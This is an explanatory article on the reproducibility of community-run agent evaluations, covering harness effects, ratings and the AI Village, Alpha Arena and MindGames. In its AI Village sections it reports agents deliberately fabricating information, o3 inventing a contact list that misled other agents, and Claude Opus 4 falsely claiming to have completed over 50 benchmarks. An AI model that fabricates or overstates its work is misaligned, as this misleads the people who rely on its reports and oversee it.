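# Reproducibility of Community-Run Agent Evaluations of Language Models

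## What community-run agent evaluations are and what it means to repeat one

A language model on its own only produces text. People turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again. An agent evaluation gives an agent a task or a game and records how it does. A *community-run* evaluation is a public one run by people outside the company that developed the model, such as volunteers, a small charity, a start-up, the hosts of an academic competition or the maintainers of an open leaderboard. Often several agents share one environment, so each one's result depends on the others. This is called a *multi-agent evaluation*. Whether anyone can repeat a result depends a good deal on what counts as the same result.

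### One run, step by step

One example is the AI Village, a group chat in which agents built on models from several companies pursue a common goal, each with its own Linux computer. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes the loop, which repeats for hours. The agent receives a prompt that describes its situation and tools and includes its memory (text it wrote earlier), recent chat messages and its own recent actions. It replies in a set format that selects one tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the chat. For a click, the project's server performs it, takes a screenshot and sends that to the model in a new prompt.

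The organisers' choices affect every step of an evaluation. They wrote the description in the prompt and decided that after 40 actions an agent should condense its context into a memory note and start afresh, which roughly determines how much it forgets. They also chose the tools, which differ between agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it uses only the command line. Gemini agents get extra reminders, such as one to make only one tool call per response, because they kept making the same mistakes. The organisers set the goal, split the chat into two rooms by model strength, approve or refuse messages to strangers, send up to about four steering messages a week, and fix the hours when everything stops. Each choice is defensible, but a second team with the same models and goal would still make many of them differently, and so would run a different test.

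The Village has no standard grader. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it "isn't a controlled experiment" and compares it to a field site.

### The vocabulary

The *harness* is all the software around the model: tools, context handling, the parsing of replies, retries, turn order and the stopping rule. Its textual part, which covers instructions, role descriptions, worked examples and the format of memory, is the *prompting scaffold*. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define the harness more formally as three procedures, $C$, $U$ and $T$. At step $t$, with the task in state $s_t$,

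$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

$C$ builds the context $c_t$ that the model $\pi$ receives, and the model produces an action $a_t$. $U$ executes the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state. $T$ determines from the state whether to stop. $C$, $U$ and $T$ make up the harness. Wang and colleagues treat the model and harness together as the agent, and attribute the score to the two combined.

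A *configuration* is the full combination under test: model version, harness, prompting scaffold, environment, budget and grader. A *run* is one execution of a configuration on a task or game, from start to stop, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of one agent's observations and actions in a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and uses "evaluation harness" for the machinery that hands out tasks and grades them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms, so two groups can both report testing "the same agent" and mean different things.

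The most common result is a *pass rate*, the share of tasks solved, usually from one attempt at each. The same agent's score can vary widely with the number of attempts and how they are counted. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three. By the same arithmetic, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

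### Budget, control and continuity

A charity runs the Village. The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, where models trade with real money. Researchers organised MindGames, in which entrants' agents play social games against each other. All of these organisers have less money, less control over the models, and less say over how long the models will exist than the models' developers do.

The Village costs on the order of $10,000 a month, according to Binksmith. Cost limits how often even established groups can repeat an evaluation. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested how much scores depend on the company hosting a model, it averaged four runs instead of the customary 8 to 32 because of the cost.

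That same test shows how little control outside evaluators have over how a model is run. Most community evaluators rent access to a model over the internet, and Epoch AI found that scores varied with the host for every open model it tried. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies. One never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so performance was the same at all three levels. An evaluator who missed that fault could easily have published a finding that extra reasoning doesn't help. Evaluators with their own hardware can avoid this problem by running the models themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with one fixed checkpoint of each of five open-weight models, but this rules out the best-known commercial models.

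Changes over time also make an evaluation harder to repeat. Agents leave the Village when companies shut their models down, and the project has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight, as Kozobarich reports. *Version drift* is harder to notice, because the model or serving system changes while the user still calls it by the same name.

### Four ways to repeat a study

In a *rerun*, the same group runs the same configuration again. In a *reproduction*, another group runs the original code and settings to see whether it gets the same result. In a *replication*, another group tests the same claim with new models, prompts or code. A *reanalysis* is a new calculation from the original logs, without new runs.

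In 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society whose definitions much of computer science follows, swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication", as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records. Plesser's history of the terms, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, gives the older version, in which a different team using the same setup was doing *replication*. Older papers may therefore use the two words with their meanings reversed.

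Even the current definitions fit hosted models badly. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those yielded all of its original results. If a model has changed since the original study, such an attempt fits neither of ACM's terms. "Reproducibility" requires the same measuring system, and a changed model is a different system. "Replicability" requires independently built materials, and Angermeir and colleagues used the original ones. They treated the two terms as interchangeable. Under the looser definitions above, running the original code counts as a reproduction even if the model has changed, and the change is one possible explanation if the results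 differ.

A study can pass one kind of repetition and fail another. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, built committees of five agents that debate a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose among three options. They ran the model on a single graphics processor with every source of randomness switched off, and exact reruns came out identical. Then they changed only the wording or formatting of the scenario, in 19 variants that kept every fact, number and option. Across 12 scenarios, the committee's final decision often changed. So the study passes the rerun perfectly, and a claim such as "this committee prefers option B" would often fail a replication, because a replicating group would write its own scenario text. (Strictly, Shimao and colleagues did the rewording themselves. That is the case of same team and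 different setup, which *Reproducibility and quality assurance in MRI* illustrates with a scanner upgrade and which the usual three-word scheme leaves nameless.)

Reanalysis is the kind of repetition that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to overinterpret. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), which reanalyzes public logs, states the limit: "Offline reanalysis reproduces estimates from archived responses, not fresh LLM generation." Reproducing the original figures exactly confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether new runs would give similar results. Still, reanalysis may be the only check outsiders can make on a one-off event, so it is useful that the Village has released over a year of transcripts.

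### The parts of a score

When two models get different scores on an agent benchmark, the gap may reflect capability, or how well each model suits the harness, or drift in the environment. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem. Writing the score as a sum makes it easier to see. For model $m$ in harness $h$ on task $i$,

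$$\text{score} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \tau_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average result is above or below $\mu$ when all harnesses are weighted equally. The harness effect $\beta_h$ is how much a harness raises or lowers every model's results. The task effect $\tau_i$ is how easy the task is, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration on the same task. Part of that variation is *nondeterminism*, which means different outputs from identical inputs and settings.

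The remaining term, the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$, measures whether this harness suits this model. Wang and colleagues found a clear example when they hid the tools behind a search function. Models would find a tool and then call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. On clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used three times as many tokens to reach the same score, while GPT-OSS-120B lost points in all four test environments.

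Suppose two groups test models A and B on the same tasks, and the overall average score is 50. Model A is in fact slightly better, with a model effect of +3 against −3 for B. The first group's harness is stronger, with an effect of +4 against −4 for the second group's. The interaction between model and harness is 5 points, in A's favour in the first harness and in B's favour in the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
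|---|---|---|
| First group's harness | 50 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 62 | 50 − 3 + 4 − 5 = 46 |
| Second group's harness | 50 + 3 − 4 − 5 = 44 | 50 − 3 − 4 + 5 = 48 |

The first group reports that A leads by 16 points, and the second reports that B leads by 4. Neither has made a mistake, and each could confirm its result by rerunning its own test. The ranking reverses because the interaction, at 5 points, is larger than the model effect, at 3. The harness effect doesn't contribute to the reversal, since it moves both models equally. Harder tasks wouldn't change the ranking either if they were equally hard for both models. For example, if both scores in the second row fell by ten points, B would still lead by 4. But a model's affinity for particular tasks is a further interaction, and it can also reorder models.

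Suppose each score also varies randomly from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If the second group ran each model once, it would see A ahead about one time in six, and would then agree with the first group by luck.

Hardy and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a measure of how far a ranking of models can be trusted. With $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, it is

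$$\frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a + \sigma^2_{e}/(n_i n_a)}$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance of the model effects, $\sigma^2_{IM}$ that of the task–model interaction, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ that of the model–harness interaction, and $\sigma^2_e$ the remainder. A value of 1 means a fully dependable ranking. More tasks shrink every source of error except the model–harness interaction, which only more harnesses can average away. In the invented example $\sigma^2_M$ is 9 and $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is 25, so with one harness the measure can never exceed 9/34, or 0.26, whatever the number of tasks. Five harnesses would lift that ceiling to 0.64.

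Real data show the same pattern. On the nine benchmarks of a public leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate values between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the values for models by at most 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore rank the pairs very dependably while providing almost no information about which model is better.

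Studies disagree about how much the model and the harness each affect scores. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, and attribute 58% of the variance in scores to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to their interaction and 18% to run-to-run variation. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving one model to another harness added 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a fixed harness added 5.1 to 6.0 points. The model mattered more in two other studies. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), model averages spanned 27.2 points, while average harness effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

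Some of this disagreement probably comes from which models each study compared. The model accounts for more of the difference in scores when the models are far apart in ability, as in *InfoOrgBench*, than when they are close, as in the *DeltaScience* swaps. The Harbor analysis also gives each model and each harness a single coefficient, so it can't capture interactions between them, and its ratio is weak evidence about reversals in ranking. The safest conclusion is that changing the harness will rarely lift a weak model over a much stronger one but can easily reorder models a few points apart, which are the ones people most want to compare.

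### Why several agents make it harder

Even a single agent's runs can diverge, because one different token changes everything the model reads afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) traces where trajectories split in this way. With several agents, the changed token also enters the other agents' prompts. In a group chat, for example, the other agents read the changed message, their replies change in turn, and those replies enter the chat as well. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls the result "path-dependent irreproducibility".

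Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced this process from its first token. They used a five-agent committee that they could replay exactly, found points where the model's two most likely next tokens were nearly tied, and disturbed the model's internal state there. They then let 15 of the runs that had diverged from the original continue to the end. All 15 stayed textually different, four showed a later change in a preference or decision, and three ended in a different final decision. Because the 15 were selected for having already diverged, three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiment also had no matched single agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the group itself adds. The earlier committee study provides part of that evidence. When Shimao and colleagues replaced the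 debate with one-shot independent judgments, decisions often became less fragile, and when they cut the agents' memory of past arguments from 15 to 3, divergence slowed in all four scenarios they tried.

Opponents are also part of the test, so a group that repeats an experiment faithfully for its own agent but replaces the opponent has changed what it measures. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. They gave each model the same persona in two formats, one plain and one descriptive. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and by 75 points against another copy of the model, from 98% down to 23%. The format also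 had a larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they faced copies of themselves, but a somewhat smaller one on DeepSeek-V3.2.

In the sum above, every opponent would need its own model effect, harness effect and interactions, so an agent's win rate depends on which opponents it faces. An agent that beats cautious players 80% of the time and aggressive ones 30% of the time wins 70% of its games in a field with four cautious players to every aggressive one, but 40% if the proportions are reversed. One remedy is a *reference pool*, a frozen set of opponents against which new agents can be rated later. A pool of hosted models lasts only as long as their providers keep serving them unchanged. Fixed strategies like those of Ye and colleagues can be reused indefinitely, but for three of the four models, testing against them would have understated how much the wording of a persona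 matters when the opponent is another language model.

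## Live experiments run only once

A group can rerun a fixed set of tasks next month, but not an experiment in which agents ask real people for donations or trade at today's prices, because by then the people will have seen the first appeal and the prices will have moved. The evidence from such an experiment is like a medical case report, in which a doctor describes one patient closely. A case report can establish that a drug sometimes causes a rash, but not how often.

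AI Village and Alpha Arena both produce evidence of this kind. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) classes the Village among "open-world evaluations", which are long, messy, real-world tasks that evaluators judge mainly by reading the logs of a few runs.

### AI Village

AI Digest, the group behind the Village, deliberately keeps one canonical Village going instead of running many and comparing them. Its members see the project less as novel research than as a way to let policymakers, journalists and the public see what current agents can do, and a single history that anyone can replay serves that purpose. A second Village would also double the bill of about $10,000 a month. (Kapoor and colleagues list the Village at about $50,000 a year, which probably reflects its smaller size in 2025.)

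Nothing in this run resets, so the agents' memory notes accumulate and carry over when the goal changes, now usually every Monday. An agent whose memory grows too long has to rewrite it in a shorter form. Each model has a single instance with a single memory, so by the tenth goal its behaviour reflects the previous nine as well as the model. For example, according to the AI Village blog's review of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote repeated interface errors into its memory during a contest to sell merchandise and came to expect that its next misclick would be a bug too. The team asks whether a fresh copy would have picked up the same habit, but has no second copy to test.

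Conditions also changed. According to AI Digest's timeline, three of the four original agents left within 23 days, in the middle of the first goal, and newer models replaced them. The daily session grew from two hours to three in July 2025 and to four in October. Until sometime that summer, viewers could write in the agents' chat, where they helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. Binksmith says this lasted until August, but the blog's review says the team closed the chat midway through the merchandise contest, which ended in mid-July. The two accounts disagree about whether viewers could still intervene in the next goal, designing a benchmark.

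The organisers also retired Grok 4 because it couldn't manage the tool calls, and o3 after it had spread hallucinated information for months, so the remaining agents are partly selected for how well they suit the harness. Readers can easily allow for staff steering because the messages appear in the chat. The extra instructions for Gemini agents and DeepSeek-V3.2's lack of a graphical interface are harder to allow for, because these differences apply only to those models and their effects are hard to separate from differences between the models themselves.

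This complicates the review's main finding, that agents from late 2025 were far more effective than those from early 2025. Some of the evidence for it is fairly good. In one chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made 8. Both comparisons hold the date and the goal fixed, though Sonnet also had months of accumulated memory. The improvement is probably real, but the Village data alone don't show how much of it is due to the models.

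In 2026 the team repeated its first goal, raising money for charity, with newer agents. The agents raised $510, down from $1,984 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest. Viewers were the main donors in 2025, but in 2026 they couldn't join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was less novel. The new agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, after spending the previous week interacting with them online. This explanation is plausible, and Tekofsky is surely right that the newer models aren't worse. But the two runs differed in so many ways that comparing their totals couldn't have refuted it. If the 2026 agents had raised $5,000, better models would have seemed an equally natural explanation.

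The team has checked the harness once, by adding a second Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over four months, the team noticed no major difference in competence between the two. Binksmith concludes that the Village harness is unlikely to be holding the models back badly compared with the best general-purpose alternatives. That seems fair for Opus 4.5, since people who watched the agent every day would presumably have noticed if Claude Code had doubled its output.

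The team could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 20%, though. Binksmith doesn't mention any measure they used to compare the two agents. Each agent had its own memory, so one bad note in the first week could have created a gap between them or hidden one. The team ran only one instance in each harness, so nobody knows how far apart two copies of Opus 4.5 would have drifted in the same harness. Running two copies in each would have given at least a rough idea. A check on one strong model also doesn't settle the matter for the other models.

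### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena has a much tidier design. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ran for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader use borrowed money to bet on a price rising or falling. Every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account. The model replied with an action (buy, sell short, hold or close), a size and an exit plan. The models had no news, no tools and no record of their earlier decisions beyond their open positions.

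All six models received the same system prompt, data and prompt template, but Nof1 didn't enable reasoning for Qwen3-Max and set it to the highest level for the other five. Qwen3-Max won with a final return of 22.3%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the contests. DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%.

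These figures depended heavily on when the contest stopped. Nof1 published Claude's account as of October 20, when it was up 23%. At that point Claude held about $91,000 of positions on a $12,300 account, all of them bets on rising prices, so a 1% fall across its coins would have cost it 7.4% of its money. A week later, both DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their stakes, but the market then fell.

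The leading model doubled its money in ten days. In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross (2025) simulated a trader buying and selling the same coins at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. The simulated trader matched the leading model's mid-contest profit about 10% of the time. Ross judged that none of the models had done better than random by the end of the season.

The 10% figure arguably flatters the leader, because it is the chance for one random trader and the leader was the best of six. If six random traders were independent, at least one of them would match that profit with probability

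$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

Returns from trading the same coins are partly correlated, which lowers the figure to somewhere between 10% and 47%. Luck could explain the lead anywhere in that range.

Nof1 wrote during the season that it didn't mean to name a permanent best model from a single run, and listed prompt bias, small samples and the short trading period among the flaws. In trial runs before the launch, the ranking of the models had changed from run to run, but some trading habits had persisted. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, and Qwen 3 took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence. Trading habits are easier to estimate reliably than rankings. At one decision every two to three minutes, a model makes roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions in 17 days, enough to estimate how often it bets on a fall, but it finishes with only one balance. Nof1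 doesn't give the number of trial runs or their results, so readers can't check how consistent the habits were.

Even the models' trading habits depend on the prompt. Early versions of the prompt listed market data from newest to oldest, and several models read it in the wrong order despite explicit notes. When the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, the models behaved inconsistently until Nof1 defined the terms. In early runs the agents also traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions. Qwen's large positions are therefore partly a response to an instruction. Another team that wrote its own sensible prompt might see different habits as well as a different winner.

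A second contest, which Nof1 called season 1.5, followed within three weeks and changed nearly everything.

| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 18, 2025 | November 20, 2025 |
| Market | Six cryptocurrencies | Tokens that track US technology stocks |
| Models | 6 | 8 |
| Conditions | One | Four: baseline, forced stop-losses, view of rivals' standings, maximum leverage |
| Accounts of $10,000 | 6 | 32 |
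| Accounts in profit | 2 | 6 |
| Best account | Qwen3-Max, +22% | Grok 4.20 with a view of its rivals, +35% |
| Accounts per model and condition | 1 | 1 |

ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was leading on the first day. By the end, Grok 4.20 had the best result, and the 32 accounts together had lost about a third of their money. Qwen, which had made 43 trades in all of season 1, made 1,418 in the condition where Grok made 158, according to a Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor carried in May 2026. The market, the data and the prompt had all changed between the seasons, so it's impossible to tell what made Qwen trade so much more often.

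The four conditions were an improvement because they tested each model under different rules in the same two weeks, but the last row of the table didn't change. Grok 4.20 gained 34.6% when it could see its rivals' standings and 12.1% across its four accounts together, so the other three averaged about 4.6%. Seeing the standings may have helped, or one account in four may have been lucky. Nof1 staked $40,000 on each model. The same money would have funded four identical accounts in a single condition, which would have shown how much their returns differ in the same market. Without that figure, there is nothing to compare Grok's 30-point gap with.

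Season 2 was supposed to bring more statistical rigour. Nof1 wrote in October 2025 that it was close to finalising the design, but according to Sina the season still hadn't begun in late November 2026. The plans now include longer contests, buy-and-hold and momentum strategies as controls, and tests that vary only how long a model reasons.

Rerunning the models on old prices does not solve this problem, because a model may have learned from its training data what those prices did next. A live test avoids memorised answers by using prices that are not yet known, which is also why it cannot be repeated. Games are easier to repeat. In AI Diplomacy, models play the negotiation board game against each other, and every game can start from the same position.

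### What one run can show

One well-documented success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, and Kapoor and colleagues' own first experiment is a good example. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000. People stepped in five times, but the team considers only one of those interventions the agent's fault, when it lost track of credentials it already had.

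It says little about the success rate. An agent with a 5% chance of success will succeed at its first attempt one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard a single success rules out only rates below 5%. If a group tries many times and publishes only the attempt that worked, the result doesn't rule out even those. (How many runs a rate needs is a question for the section on repeated runs.)

A long run contains enough events to compute rates, but those rates describe only that run. The Village team searched 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, or about six per 10,000 summaries. This rate comes from one Village in 2025, with its particular models and accumulated memories, and nobody knows how much a second Village would differ. The search also missed any fabrication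 without a stated intention, and the AI Village review describes many false claims of that sort.

Causes are hard to establish from a single live run because nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. At one point o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. This shows that a hallucination can spread through a group of agents, but not that working in a group makes agents worse overall. In a few experiments the team gave a Village goal to one agent on its own, and it was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

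The team learned more about causes when it reran a goal with one thing changed. In a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating and others copied them. When the team repeated the contest without the shared messages, agents stuck with whichever game they landed on first. The review doesn't give the number of such reruns, but even a couple are better evidence about the chat's effect than months of the main run.

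A single live run is weakest as evidence for ranking agents. Kapoor and colleagues warn that in evaluations with so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. In the Village's merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 came first with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. The customers were often viewers of the project, so a few enthusiastic fans could have produced the whole gap. Rankings from several contests are slightly better evidence. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading arenas and found at least one profitable model in each, which is roughly what luck would produce with several entrants per arena. The median model made money in only two arenas, which is firmer evidence that these agents struggle to make money. It doesn't show that they trade worse than chance, because fees make random traders lose money too.

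### Reanalysis of the released records

What outsiders can still do with a finished run depends on the records. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* holds about 1.14 million computer actions with their screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. A dated log of changes to the harness helps researchers separate shifts in behaviour from changes in the software. AI Digest reviews each request for access by hand. It hasn't released the harness code, and it keeps back the exact prompts, though it may share them with vetted researchers. So an outsider can reanalyse the Village but can't reproduce it. (Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of checking "replicability".)

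The records could resolve some of the doubts above. Viewer messages are timestamped and have their own label, so anyone with access can look up when they stopped. The records also include the full message streams of the Claude Code agents, so someone could count what the two copies of Opus 4.5 finished instead of relying on the team's impression.

Memory entries can also show where a strange belief came from. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 was avoiding a long list of discussion threads to prevent a "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky compared its memory before and after a rewrite and found that the agent had originally made a sensible note that agents in those threads were only talking to themselves. While shortening its notes, it had turned this observation into a danger. The comparison is evidence about the cause of only one belief in one agent.

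The agents' claims need checking against the screenshots. In the summer of 2025, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests. A language model writes the daily summaries without seeing the computer sessions, and the public timeline drew on those summaries in its account that Opus 4 "blazed through 50+ benchmarks". The team's later review found that Opus 4 had completed only a fraction of them. A researcher who counted achievements from the chat alone would have made the same mistake.

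Alpha Arena's exchange keeps a public record of every trade, so outsiders can confirm them. Ross could also add a missing control group afterwards, by simulating random trades, without access to any of the models. The Village's records don't allow a similar control, because nobody can simulate a random fundraiser in the same way.

Each prompt in the contest contained everything the model saw at that moment, so anyone with the full prompt could also send it to the same model a hundred times and count how often it buys. That would measure how much of a decision was chance without recreating that day's market. Nof1 kept season 1's system prompt private, but according to Sina it has published the original prompts for season 1.5, so the test is possible for that season while its models remain available.

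## Open tournaments and the ratings they produce

Because games are easy to repeat, tournaments can supply the many comparable results that live experiments lack. The rules also determine the winner, so tournaments avoid the faulty graders that have affected other leaderboards. But two agents' results are comparable only if the agents face similar opponents, which they often don't in an open tournament. Entrants join and leave at different times, and matchmaking software tends to pair agents of similar strength. Organisers therefore usually fit a statistical model that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and publish each agent's estimated skill as its rating.

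### How games become ratings

For games between two players, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each agent $i$ has a positive skill $\pi_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An agent with skill 3 beats an agent with skill 1 three times out of four. The software looks for the skills that make the observed results most probable. Predictions depend only on the ratios between skills, so doubling every skill doesn't change them. The Elo scale used in chess expresses these ratios as differences, with 400 points for each factor of ten.

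The model also predicts results for pairs that have never met. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fitted skills imply that A would usually beat C. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), this inference requires an unbiased sample of games, constant conditions, and a chain of games that links every agent to every other.

It also assumes that agents don't beat each other in a cycle, but in some games they do. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 troops among three fields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. Suppose each of three agents always uses its own fixed division. The agent that plays (10, 10, 0) beats the one that plays (7, 7, 6), which beats the one that plays (12, 3, 5), which beats the first. If all three meet equally often, Bradley–Terry rates them equally and predicts even odds for games whose results are certain.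 If five more entrants copy (7, 7, 6), the (10, 10, 0) agent gets the highest rating, even though its strategy hasn't changed.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to games with many players and one winner:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the skill of player $i$ and the sum covers everyone in the game. A player with skill 5.64 against six players of skill 1 wins with probability 5.64/11.64, or 48%. Seven equal players would each win 14% of the time. Against a single opponent of skill 3.10, the same player wins 5.64/8.74 of the time, or about 65%. The formula implies that the ratio between two players' chances stays the same whoever else is playing.

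TrueSkill describes each agent's skill by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A new agent typically starts at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$. After each game the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls, with larger changes when the result is surprising or the agent's rating is still uncertain. Each game also usually shrinks $\sigma$. TrueSkill also works for teams and for games with different numbers of players. With its standard settings, an agent rated five points above another should win about 80% of the time if both ratings are well established.

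The uncertainty is easy to overlook. In one ranking from the MindGames competition, for the word game Codenames, the six highest-rated agents had played between one and five games each. The leader had a rating of 31.4 with a $\sigma$ of 6.7 after a single win. The seventh-place agent had a rating of 30.4 with a $\sigma$ of 1.4 after 75 games. Ranking by $\mu - 3\sigma$, a common precaution, would give these two agents scores of 11.3 and 26.2. The MindGames organisers instead required agents to play at least 30 games to qualify.

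### MindGames

MindGames took place at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which the organisers and participating teams wrote together, reports 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The agents played four games:

- Colonel Blotto, as above, over several rounds.
- A three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players chat before each decision.
- Codenames, in which two teams of two compete and one partner gives one-word clues to the other.
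- Secret Mafia, in which two of six players are secretly Mafia. They eliminate players at night, and everyone votes to eliminate a suspect by day.

One ranking combined the first three games and another covered Secret Mafia alone. Each ranking had an Efficient division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for anything else.

The first stage, from July to October 2025, was an open ladder where teams could keep revising their agents. It produced 25,307 games, but the ratings were unreliable. The organisers had kept some baseline agents permanently online so that entrants would always have an opponent, and entrants could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones.

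For the second stage, in October and November, the organisers froze the submissions and reset all ratings. They held the baselines' ratings fixed, matched entrants mainly with each other, and raised the minimum number of games to 50 in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the others. This stage produced 4,264 games. The organisers collected the Efficient division's agents and ran them over three days. Unlimited agents played through the live matchmaking system over two weekends.

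A team called In2AI won the three-game ranking in both divisions with an 8-billion-parameter model it had trained on the games, ahead of agents that prompted GPT-5. In the Unlimited division's Colonel Blotto, In2AI entered the same checkpoint twice, with different settings for output randomness. The two copies won 86% and 88% of their games and got ratings of 41.6 and 41.3. This is only one pair, but it suggests that ratings within a single event can be quite stable.

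Ratings are harder to compare between events, or even between divisions. In2AI's Efficient entry won 87% of its Colonel Blotto games, about the same share, and was rated 36.8 against a different set of opponents. In Secret Mafia, the Efficient leader won 73% of its games and was rated 27.2, while the Unlimited leader won 83% and was rated 13.9. Neither comparison shows which agent is better, and the organisers advise readers to interpret rankings within one division.

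### Rising on other agents' errors

The four games treated invalid actions differently, which affected what their ratings measured. The last three rows of the table describe each game's top-ranked Efficient agent, which came from In2AI in the first three games and from the team RLGaming in Secret Mafia.

| | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Secret Mafia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-stage games | 1,491 | 1,012 | 879 | 882 |
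| Result of an invalid action | Two in a row lose the game | Software substitutes "cooperate" | An illegal clue loses the game | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player; software corrects some other errors |
| Games with a recorded error | 8.5% | 0% | 38.6% | 50.3% |
| Leader's games | 98 | 195 | 69 | 130 |
| With an error by the leader | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| With an error by another player | 1 | 0 | 34 | 129 |

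In Secret Mafia, an agent could rise in the rankings just by producing valid moves while others failed. The Mafia win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. A game starts with two Mafia against four others, and the first night's killing usually leaves two against three. If one of those three then casts two invalid votes in a row, the software removes it and the Mafia win without deceiving anyone. Games that ended through such failures lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game takes 8 to 12. The organisers call this an "error-survival confound" and conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reflect robustness to other agents' failures.

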